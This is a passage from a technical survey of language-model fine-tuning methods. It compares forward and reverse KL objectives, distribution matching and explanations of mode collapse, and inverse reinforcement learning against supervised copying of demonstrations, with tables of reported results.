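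The forward-KL loss is closely related to the older method, DPG. On the policy's own samples, a step that lowers this loss is proportional to [p(y)/π(y) − 1]∇log π(y), which is DPG's update with its 2022 baseline, divided by Z. In Fawkes and Hartford's tests on a synthetic grid, the forward-KL loss found more of the separate high-reward regions than the reverse-KL loss did. In their tests on language models, losses that favour coverage also gave more varied policies.

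### Where "absorbed" is accurate

Energy-based targets were "absorbed" into RLHF only in the sense that the mathematics matches. Researchers were using KL penalties on sequence models by 2017, three years before GDC, and Korbak and colleagues note that Ziegler and colleagues had briefly mentioned the resulting optimum in 2019, so RLHF did not take its target from distributional control. The two approaches shared older ideas, and the proof connecting them came in 2022, when RLHF was already taking over. "Absorbed" describes DPO better, because its developers worked directly with the target and cited the distributional-control papers.

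"Absorbed" describes IRL fairly well. Developers continued to infer a reward and use the usual model of human choice, and DPO also uses the link between a policy and the reward it implies. But they lost any information that only demonstrations contain.

The view that the methods were absorbed does not fit distributional control. RLHF uses the same form of target and much of the same algebra to fit it, but has no step in which someone decides what the outputs should look like as a group. A developer who wanted a more helpful assistant didn't need that step, but the standard recipe had no replacement for it if a developer wanted half of all biographies to describe women.

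## Whether diversity is lost through the target or through the way it is approximated

Distribution matching requires choosing a target and a divergence for fitting the policy to it. Distributional control used the forward KL, while KL-penalized reward maximization is equivalent to using the reverse KL. If the reverse KL is what makes trained models repeat themselves, developers lost diversity by passing over the forward-KL methods. But if the usual target is already narrow, a policy that matches it perfectly will be narrow too, and returning to the forward KL will not help by itself. Researchers have defended both explanations since 2025.

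### What the usual target contains

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses the simplest case, in which correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the same reward, however repetitive its answers are.

A KL penalty with coefficient β breaks the tie. The target then multiplies the base model's weight on every correct answer by exp(1/β). If the base model is right half the time, the target is right 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.995% of the time at β = 0.1. As β falls towards zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which here is the base model restricted to correct answers.

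A policy that matched the filtered model would solve every problem the base model can ever solve, on the first attempt, and its correct answers would be as varied as the base model's. So if training with right-or-wrong rewards pushes pass@k below the base model's on the training problems, the policy has not reached this target.

Reverse-KL training cannot use the filtered model directly as its target. A standard language model gives every wrong answer some probability, which makes the reverse KL infinite, while the forward KL stays finite.

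### Why a weak penalty can favour concentrated answers

Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three answers are correct. The table compares four policies, with descriptive labels. Each score is the share of correct answers minus β times the KL divergence from the base model.

| Policy | Probabilities | Correct | Score, β = 0.1 | Score, β = 0.01 | Forward KL from filtered model |
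|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0 |
| Varied | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 93% | 0.886 | 0.926 | 0.07 |
| Concentrated | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 98% | 0.858 | 0.968 | 0.91 |
| Single answer | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.770 | 0.977 | Infinite |

The varied policy is almost the filtered model with a few mistakes added. It beats the concentrated policy at β = 0.1 but loses to it at β = 0.01. The concentrated policy is right 5 percentage points more often and diverges from the base model by 0.78 nats more, so the ranking switches at β = 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Below that value, the extra accuracy outweighs the lost variety. The varied policy always does better on forward KL, which doesn't depend on β.

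The filtered model has the best score in both columns, so this argument works only if the policy cannot match it. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot. A model can memorize one correct answer by learning one token at each step, but to reproduce the filtered model, it must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers diverge. For some checks, earlier work has proved that no standard language model can do this. But Dymetman picked the policies in this example by hand and compared their scores, so the example doesn't show which of them training would find.

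A second toy example does involve training. The policy writes sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The policy picks each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot directly match the last symbol to the first. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), 97% of its outputs were the sequence 0, 0, 0. The best policy of the same type under the forward KL stayed far closer to the filtered model, but it was correct only 39% of the time, compared with about 35% for the base model. In this example, the forward KL preserved variety by giving up nearly all of the possible gain in accuracy.

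Dymetman also tried a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. It still collapsed when training started from the base model with a weak penalty, because the steep early gains in accuracy drew it towards a single answer. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. A policy can therefore miss a good target even when it has the capacity to represent it. The result also suggests keeping the reverse KL but starting with a stronger penalty and gradually weakening it.

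### α-DPG and the Lean experiment

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested a revival of DPG that makes the divergence adjustable. Dymetman was also a member of this group. Their method, α-DPG, always uses the filtered model as its target. A setting α selects the divergence, with 0 giving the forward KL and values approaching 1 giving the reverse KL. The update for an answer is proportional to

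(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1

where p is the target and π the policy. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero, so it always scores −1. Suppose the policy gives a correct answer only a hundredth of its target probability. The score is then 99 at α = 0, 9 at α = 0.5 and 0.005 at α = 0.999. With α near 1, all correct answers score about the same, and the method turns into REINFORCE with a right-or-wrong reward. With low α, it strongly boosts correct answers that the policy has neglected.

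These large scores bring back DPG's noise problem. Without a limit on them, training was unstable at α = 0.5 and below, so Kruszewski and colleagues clipped scores at 10. The method also needs Z for each problem, which here is the base model's chance of solving it. They estimated Z from the four answers already sampled for the problem during training. Using 128 base-model answers instead gave no clear improvement.

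The test used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. A 7-billion-parameter prover trained on about 10,000 problems, with 200 more held out for testing. The table shows some of the results in percent.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 |
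| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Training directly on pass@k | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

The α-DPG rows give the most informative comparison because they share a target and differ only in the divergence. Moving α from 0.25 to 0.999 raised pass@1 by almost 10 points, but it lowered pass@256 by 7 and reduced the variety of proof steps. This is good evidence that the divergence affects diversity when the target stays the same. On one problem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined, GRPO produced 16 identical proofs.

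The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret because GRPO ran without a KL penalty, so its objective did not favor any particular mix of correct answers. Its loss of coverage could come from this as much as from the reverse KL. With a strong KL penalty, GRPO's coverage was only 1.5 points (three problems out of 200) below the best α-DPG result. The bonus for unlikely answers, a simple change to the reward, did about as well as α-DPG at α = 0.9.

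The gain in coverage over the base model was also small, at four problems. The best setting of α therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can check. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

The experiment did not include an obvious competitor, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a developer samples answers from the base model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest in the ordinary way. Kruszewski and colleagues show that this also minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model. It wastes many samples on hard problems, and the policy can overfit because the pool of examples is fixed. But it is simple and stable, so the experiment does not establish whether a developer would have needed DPG to get the forward KL's coverage.

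### The argument that the target is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself often causes the trouble. Under the usual penalty, the relative probability of two answers in the target is

log[p(y₁)/p(y₂)] = log[a(y₁)/a(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

where a is the base model and r the reward. Dividing by a small β turns a tiny difference in reward into an enormous difference in probability. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a common setting of β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable. A policy that matched this target perfectly would give only the top-scoring answer.

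If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears. A correct answer that is 15 times as likely as another under the base model stays 15 times as likely in the target, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a distribution diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability. *SAGE* (2026) similarly criticizes training with the reverse-KL penalty for neglecting rare correct answers.

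The target can destroy variety that the base model had when rewards are graded, such as those from a reward model, but with right-or-wrong rewards it keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers. Kruszewski and colleagues regard keeping those proportions as preserving diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues regard it as failing to create any. Much of their disagreement is about which standard to use. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target cannot explain why a trained model covers fewer problems than its base model, because the target covers every problem the base model covers.

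GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward to make the target even. In each batch, it takes the answers above a quality threshold and finds the one that is most likely under the base model, z. Every other good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log[a(z)/a(y)]

With β = 0.1, an answer that is 15 times less likely than z under the base model gets a bonus of 0.27. This exactly offsets its lower probability, so the two answers are equally likely in the target.

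In the first test of MARA, a 3-billion-parameter model had to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Under ordinary training, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which the base model was more likely to output. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often.

This result is weaker evidence against the target than it seems. With equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a perfectly trained policy would produce some 2s unless the base model almost never did. The target also cannot make 2 more common than 1, so training must have failed to reach the target in any run that ended on 2. MARA may have helped by continually boosting whichever number was becoming less common.

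A second test used a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a learned reward on creative questions. The last column shows how many meaningfully different answers the model gave.

| Method | Reward in training | Reward from a different model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9 | 1.17 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 14.8 | 1.32 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 15.6 | 1.28 | 3.9 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 15.4 | 1.45 | 4.1 |
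| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 15.3 | 1.60 | 4.6 |

MARA improved the independent reward and kept the training reward high. The standard errors on the number of distinct answers are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version is hardly distinguishable from RLOO. The forward-KL version's advantage is more convincing. Diversity measured by differences in meaning remained lower than before training for every method. In a drug-design test, MARA found 4 to 12% more high-scoring molecules, but their broader structural variety did not consistently improve.

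An even target also discards information. The base model's preferences among correct answers help show which ones are natural, clear or useful, and a simple check doesn't measure those qualities. If a thousand awkward proofs pass the check for every readable one, a target that weights them all equally gives readable proofs a total probability of only about 0.1%. In practice, MARA avoids the worst of this because it can boost only answers that the policy samples. Still, a more even target is not always better, and the right target depends on what the developer wants the variety for.

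### Two uses of the forward KL

Papers seem to conflict partly because they use "forward KL" for different purposes. Kruszewski and colleagues use it to fit the policy to the filtered model. Other researchers add it to the reward as a penalty for moving away from the base model. This penalty requires the policy to keep covering everything the base model writes, including its mistakes.

Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 2% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 68%. The table shows the best possible policy under each objective, with β = 0.1 for the penalties.

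| Objective | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward with a reverse-KL penalty | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.01% |
| Reward with a forward-KL penalty | 87.6% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Forward-KL fit to the filtered model | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0% |

The ratio of 15 to 1 is the same in every row, so the forward-KL penalty does not make the rarer correct answer more common relative to the other one. It only leaves more wrong answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this penalized objective is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. We can therefore infer little about DPG from evidence about forward-KL penalties, or vice versa.

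Forward KL has another weakness as a penalty meant to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a bell-shaped base distribution with a policy that moves 5% of its probability to a distant region. The forward KL stays at about 0.05 nats however far away that region is, because the base model's outputs have lost only 5% of their probability. The reverse KL is about 0.7 nats when the region is six standard deviations away, and it grows with the square of the distance. A developer who wants to discourage bizarre outputs therefore has good reason to use reverse KL for the penalty, even if forward KL is better for fitting a target.

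Even the label "reverse KL" can be misleading. GRPO usually estimates its penalty for each token as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's probability under the base model divided by its probability under the policy. The average of this quantity over the policy's tokens is the reverse KL. But training follows its gradient, (1 − u)∇log π, whose average is

Σ π(token)(1 − u) ∇log π(token) = −Σ a(token) ∇log π(token)

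This is the gradient of the next-token forward KL from the base model to the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that GRPO may have used the forward KL by accident. The strongly penalized GRPO run in the Lean experiment may therefore not be a clean test of the reverse KL.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that GRPO's usual penalty counts only each token's own departure from the base model. An early token can also steer the rest of the answer into text the base model would rarely write, and the penalty ignores this later effect when updating that token. Yao and colleagues add the missing term to each token's update. In their main large-model test, the corrected reverse-KL penalty improved pass@16 and kept outputs more varied than the usual version did. Part of the damage that other papers attribute to the reverse KL may therefore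 come from implementing it incorrectly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, likewise describe the choices of direction, normalization and estimator as scattered across the literature and often entangled with the use of older samples.

### Further evidence for and against the forward KL

The broadest comparison of divergences comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*. They first sample eight answers to each training problem from the base model. If most are correct, they store a correct answer and train the policy to keep producing it. On the harder problems, they use ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL term. They call the training on stored answers a forward-KL penalty, but because they keep only correct answers, it works more like fitting the policy to a filtered base model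 on the easy problems.

The table shows results in percent for a version with the forward KL and one with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. Bird and Spider test how well models write database queries, and the training data was similar to Bird. The mathematics rows average several tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

| Test | Base | GRPO | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon |
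|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, one attempt | 42.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| Bird, pass@16 | 75.0 | 67.7 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 72.4 |
| Spider, pass@16 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics after database training (Llama) | 60.4 | 52.4 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics after mathematics training (Llama) | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics after mathematics training (Qwen) | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

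Forward and reverse KL performed almost equally on Bird. Forward KL did better on tasks further from the training data, and its largest lead was more than 12 points, on mathematics after database training. This suggests that it helped mainly by preventing forgetting. The stored correct answers alone could have provided much of that benefit, since rehearsing old material is a familiar way to prevent forgetting.

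When Li and colleagues used the whole training set for both parts of the method, pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the base model's, but accuracy on a single attempt fell to 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's. The Lean experiment showed a similar trade-off.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reaches a conclusion about forgetting that is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, though it looks like the opposite. It describes supervised fine-tuning as minimizing a forward KL and reinforcement learning as minimizing a reverse KL, and explains why the second may cause less forgetting. If the new training data contain only the new task, minimizing the forward KL moves probability away from old abilities to cover that data, whereas reinforcement learning can improve the new behaviour without changing the old. But the forward KL protects any behaviour its target contains, and Li and colleagues'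 target includes the old behaviour because their stored answers come from the base model.

The strongest evidence for blaming the approximation comes from a task where the right distribution is known. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on a grid with several symmetric, equally rewarding regions. GRPO collapsed onto one region, and so did FlowRL, despite its explicit target. The paper offers a third explanation, that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse. Its fix, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability, and it recovered all the regions. This is closely related to DPG's division by q(x).

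Claims of mathematical guarantees for the forward KL need more caution. *TMPO* (2026), which applies distribution matching to image generators, points out that a small forward KL limits how far any output's probability can be from its target. The limit is the square root of half the divergence, so at 0.02 nats it allows an error of up to 0.1. A solution with a target probability of 0.01 could disappear completely without exceeding that limit. The inequality also holds for the reverse KL, so it gives no reason to prefer either direction.

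These results suggest that diversity is lost mainly through the approximation when answers are scored only as right or wrong, and that the target is a serious cause when rewards are graded and the penalty is weak. They support using the forward KL to fit a target more than using it as a penalty. They do not show that it is the only way to keep coverage, because stronger or corrected penalties, rehearsal and changes to the reward have also helped.

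### An experiment that could decide

The existing experiments mostly vary either the target or the way it is approximated. Kruszewski and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the divergence. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) mainly varied the target, comparing targets based on task rewards, on a sharpened base model, and on both. In its tests with 3-billion-parameter models, training on sharpening alone was highly unstable.

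A decisive experiment would vary the target and the divergence independently. It could use three targets: the filtered model, an even distribution over the correct answers found, and the target implied by a graded reward with a weak penalty. For each target, researchers would train one policy with the forward KL, one with the reverse KL and one with a divergence in between. For the reverse KL, the first two targets would have to be smoothed to give wrong answers a tiny probability. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing in its reverse-KL experiments, and derives rewards for both directions of KL and for the Jensen-Shannon divergence when the target is known.

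If the approximation is the main cause of lost diversity, the forward KL should improve coverage for both the filtered model and the even target, and switching between these targets should matter less. If the target is the main cause, a more varied target should produce more varied policies, whichever divergence the researchers use. Both could contribute, in which case the forward KL would help only when the target is itself varied.

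Every policy would need equally careful tuning and the same amount of computation, including any spent on estimating Z or collecting answers beforehand. The test set should also be larger than 200 problems. With a pass@256 of about 87%, the standard error from 200 problems is 2.4 percentage points, as large as several of the differences in the Lean experiment. With 2,000 problems it would be about 0.75 points. Small tasks like Dymetman's would let researchers measure the distance to the target exactly. Raising α during training, as Kruszewski and colleagues suggest, could separate the effect of the training path from that of the final optimum.

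The comparison should also include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If it matched DPG's coverage with the same compute, the developers who rejected DPG would have lost little that they couldn't have got from ordinary fine-tuning, even if the forward KL was the better choice.

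## Whether learning a reward from demonstrations beats copying them

The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to make each demonstrated answer as probable as possible, one token at a time. IRL instead infers a reward from the same answers and then trains the model to maximise it. The two methods give the same result when data are unlimited and the reward is unrestricted, so experiments are needed to show which works better in practice. In language model experiments from the late 2010s, copying clearly worked better, but most experiments since 2024 favour learning a reward, at least as an addition to copying.

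### How adversarial imitation works

Adversarial imitation is the form of IRL that researchers have most often tried on text. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016). The policy first answers the same prompts as the demonstrators. A second network, the discriminator, then learns to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers. Its score becomes the reward, and the policy trains to write answers that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. The discriminator then trains on the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

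Suppose the demonstrators give an answer 30% of the time and the policy gives it 10% of the time. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of answers from each, its best estimate that this answer is a demonstration is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, turn this probability D into the reward

log D − log(1 − D)

For an ideal discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrators' probability to the policy's, which is log 3 or about 1.1 here. The reward is negative for answers the policy gives more often than the demonstrators do. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the reward is minus the reverse KL from the policy to the demonstrators. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL, which is easier because it needs only samples from the demonstrators. The reverse KL also needs the probability that the demonstrators would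 write each of the policy's answers. This is unknown, but the discriminator supplies an estimate. GAIL itself uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

### The language GAN test

The text versions grew out of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a discriminator in the same way. SeqGAN (2017) adapted the idea to text by training the generator with REINFORCE. To score an unfinished sentence, SeqGAN completed it several times and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completions.

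The motivation for using GANs was a mismatch called exposure bias. In supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next word of a human text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. A GAN trains on its own text, so it avoids this mismatch. RankGAN, MaliGAN, TextGAN, LeakGAN and an explicit IRL version soon followed, and nearly all the papers reported better quality than ordinary training but did not measure diversity.

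*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how misleading this was. In one common test, a fixed network generates artificial sentences for training a model. The model gets a lower score, which is better, when the fixed network assigns higher probability to the model's outputs.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL version | 6.91 |
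| Ordinary training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

Ordinary training looked worst until Caccia and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature, which needs no retraining. But at a temperature of 0.001 the model repeats one sentence, so a useless model can get the best score. They therefore measured quality and diversity together over a range of temperatures. On news sentences, ordinary training gave better quality than every GAN at any given level of diversity. At one temperature, for example, it scored 0.32 for quality and 0.41 for repetition, on measures that count shared phrases of up to five words. LeakGAN had lower quality (0.27) and more repetition (0.51).

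Caccia and colleagues tried hard to make the GANs do well. They built their own GAN from the improvements in several papers, including a baseline and pretraining by ordinary methods, and tried 300 configurations of it but only 50 of ordinary training. The best GANs had very low learning rates and long pretraining, which suggests that they did well by staying close to the model trained by copying. The GAN's outputs also became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began.

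The test covered only short texts written without prompts, and it used only automatic measures. Caccia and colleagues themselves found that text could match human writing on the phrase-based quality measure and still make little sense. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap between GANs and ordinary training. Its GAN did slightly better on one combined measure of quality and diversity, but produced less diverse text on another measure.

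Even so, this is a clear case of researchers abandoning a method after a fair test. Ordinary training was simpler, needed less computation and did better on the quality that GANs were supposed to improve. The case also complicates the view that benchmarks hid the strengths of neglected methods. Here, the older benchmarks ignored diversity, which made GANs look better than they were, and better measurement revealed their weakness.

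### Whether copying errors multiply

Exposure bias has also been analyzed theoretically. Suppose a policy copies the demonstrator correctly 99% of the time at each step of a 100-step task and loses one point for each mistake. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it loses 0.01 × 100 = 1 point on average. But a mistake may put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it keeps making mistakes. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can then grow with the square of the task's length, which gives a bound of 0.01 × 100² = 100 points. The bound is pessimistic in this example because 37% of attempts contain no mistakes. A policy that never recovers from its first mistake would lose about 37 points on average, still far more than 1.

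One remedy is to let the policy act and ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches. If mistakes are recoverable, the bound on total error then grows in proportion to the length of the task. Adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL also train the policy on situations it reaches itself, but the discriminator only scores the policy's behavior and does not show what the expert would have done, so the same guarantee does not automatically apply.

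Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the gap is smaller than researchers had thought. They study copying with the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models. The earlier argument starts from an error rate per step, whereas they bound how far the policy departs from the demonstrator over the whole task. For example, suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth at most 1 point. A policy with a 1% chance of making any mistake during the task loses at most 1 point on average, even if it never recovers from a mistake.

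Their bound for copying depends on how rewards add up. If the demonstrator always makes the same choice in the same situation and one network handles every step, the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length when each step can earn a point, and doesn't grow with length when the total reward is fixed, as when only the final answer counts. Under the same conditions, they prove that asking the expert cannot do better without further assumptions about the policy.

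The conditions do not fit language perfectly. Human writers give different answers to the same prompt, and Foster and colleagues show that squared growth can be unavoidable with such demonstrators unless mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues also assume that the policy can match the demonstrator exactly, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make copying worse. The results of their simplified language experiments were mostly similar, though less clear.

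The theory therefore gives no general reason to expect copying to fail on long texts. Caccia and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. Exposure bias should have hurt ordinary training most on their longer texts, but ordinary training still performed better on them.

### Learning a reward without a discriminator

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested both GAIL and a method called IQLearn, which avoids the contest between two networks. For each demonstrated token, their version of IQLearn minimizes

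−log π(token|s) + λ[ν(s) + log π(token|s) − γν(s′)]²

where s is the text so far, s′ is the text after the token, γ is the discount factor and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term is ordinary copying. The bracket is the reward that the policy implies, as in maximum-entropy IRL, so the second term penalizes large implied rewards. The value ν comes from the raw scores that the network assigns to possible next tokens. Copying ignores the overall level of these scores, but the second term links the levels at successive positions, so later tokens affect what the model learns at earlier ones. Setting λ to zero gives copying exactly.

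The researchers fine-tuned models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Compared with copying, IQLearn improved task performance slightly and diversity by more. On English-to-German translation, copying scored 32.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while IQLearn scored between 33.7 and 35.7 at seven values of λ. When the researchers varied PaLM 2's temperature, copying still did better in part of the range, mainly where accuracy was low.

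This was a fairly good test of copying. Both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, and Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried copying with a bonus for randomness. They stopped translation training early to limit overfitting. But they don't report searching separately for copying's best learning rate. IQLearn's updates took 4% to 44% longer than copying's, depending on model size, so the two methods used similar but not equal computation.

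GAIL's results gave much less reason to revise the 2018 verdict. Each update took roughly three to six times as long as an update with copying, including the time to generate text. On the smaller models, GAIL had to start from a model that had already learned by copying, and on PaLM 2 it was very hard to keep stable. Part of the problem is that a language model controls when its answer ends. It can avoid negative rewards from the discriminator by ending its answer at once, or collect more positive rewards by writing up to the length limit. On summarization, adding the ordinary copying loss reduced this problem.

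Wulfmeier and colleagues also used a small maze to examine why training on fresh samples from the policy added little to task performance. This training raised success by more than 11% when the learner could go back after a wrong move, but made much less difference when it could not. Ordinary text generation resembles the second case because a model cannot delete a token it has written.

### Using the reward to choose among answers

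Sun and van der Schaar avoided repeated adversarial training differently, by training a discriminator once and using it to choose the best of several answers. They fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then trained the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The obvious choice was to compare the demonstrations themselves with the original model's answers, but GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, so a discriminator could succeed by recognizing GPT-4's phrasing without learning anything about quality.

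GPT-4 judged answers chosen this way more helpful than the fine-tuned model's 93% of the time and less helpful 3% of the time. On harmlessness, they won 68% of comparisons and lost 18%. But the copying baseline produced only one answer, so it used far less computation. The researchers used standardized settings for their fine-tuning methods, and a separately tuned baseline might have done better. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

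Comparing two rewards is more informative because both had the same chance to select responses. The reward learned from demonstrations beat one learned from human comparisons 42% to 23% on harmlessness but lost 32% to 38% on helpfulness, and the remainder were ties. This suggests that demonstrations can be used to train a useful reward model, at least for the small models tested, GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

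The improvement does not show that the discriminator found information that copying had missed. An ideal discriminator between the fine-tuned and original models would give each answer a reward of log(fine-tuned probability/original probability), which a developer can calculate directly from the models. Selecting answers by that ratio would have been a natural control. Without that control, the improvement could come from selection itself or from the discriminator's imperfect approximation of the ratio, which might generalize in a helpful way.

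### Learning the reasoning that demonstrations leave out

Reward learning has a clearer advantage when demonstrations contain only part of what the model must produce. A textbook may give the answer to a problem without the false starts that led to it. If the model reasons before answering, its probability of giving the demonstrated answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning, which nobody can calculate. Training on the answer alone avoids the sum but teaches the model to skip the reasoning. Rewarding the answer lets the model try different reasoning and reinforces whatever leads to better answers.

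*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses this idea in a method called RARO. One language model plays both policy and critic. The critic sees a demonstrated answer and a policy answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the demonstration or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing between two equally good answers would earn only 0.5 on average, so the critic does better by declaring a tie when it cannot tell them apart. The policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the demonstration and 0.6 for a tie, so it gets a steady reward for matching the demonstrator instead of one that depends on the critic's guess.

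The table shows accuracy in percent, except for poetry, where it shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human original. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath contains general mathematics problems. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Test and model size | Before training | Copying answers | RARO | With a verifier |
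|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | |

The Countdown results support the explanation about reasoning. When Cai and colleagues limited RARO to 256 tokens, it scored 33.1%, below copying's 40.7%. RARO matched copying at 512 tokens and reached 61.3% at 4,096, while copying's score stayed the same. RARO's model had learned to try a combination, note that the result was too high and try another. This let it recover from a mistake by continuing to write, even though it could not delete earlier tokens.

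The copying baseline was weaker than it could have been. Cai and colleagues list one training configuration for it, though they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data. Copying ran on 8 processors, while RARO used 16 for the smaller models and 32 for the largest. On DeepMath, copying made the 7-billion-parameter model worse, probably because the model learned to answer without working through the problem. DeepMath includes example solutions with reasoning, but the researchers withheld them from every method because RARO cannot use them. That makes sense for studying demonstrations without reasoning, but a developer who had the full solutions would want to know whether copying them works better.

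Cai and colleagues also trained a model to copy the known answers together with explanations that the original model had written for them. At 7 billion parameters, it scored 48.6% on DeepMath, 9 points below RARO. The best alternative without a verifier, which rewarded reasoning that made the demonstrated answer more probable, scored 49.3%. These comparisons are stronger evidence for RARO's advantage on mathematics than the comparison with copying answers alone.

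### A reward made from named features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes PARED, a method that restricts the discriminator to eight features of an answer. A 27-billion-parameter model scores the answer's helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other features describe its topics and length. The discriminator combines these features, their squares and their products into one score, so a developer can inspect how much each contributes. PARED trains the policy on this score with a KL penalty and regularly updates the discriminator on new answers.

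The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version, excluding ties, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The first three columns use prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the last uses a general instruction dataset. "Judge scores" means training directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a discriminator.

| Training | Qwen, 4,000 examples | Qwen, 500 examples | Gemma, 4,000 examples | Qwen, general instructions |
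|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Copying, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |
| Copying, then judge scores | 73.8% | | 75.9% | |

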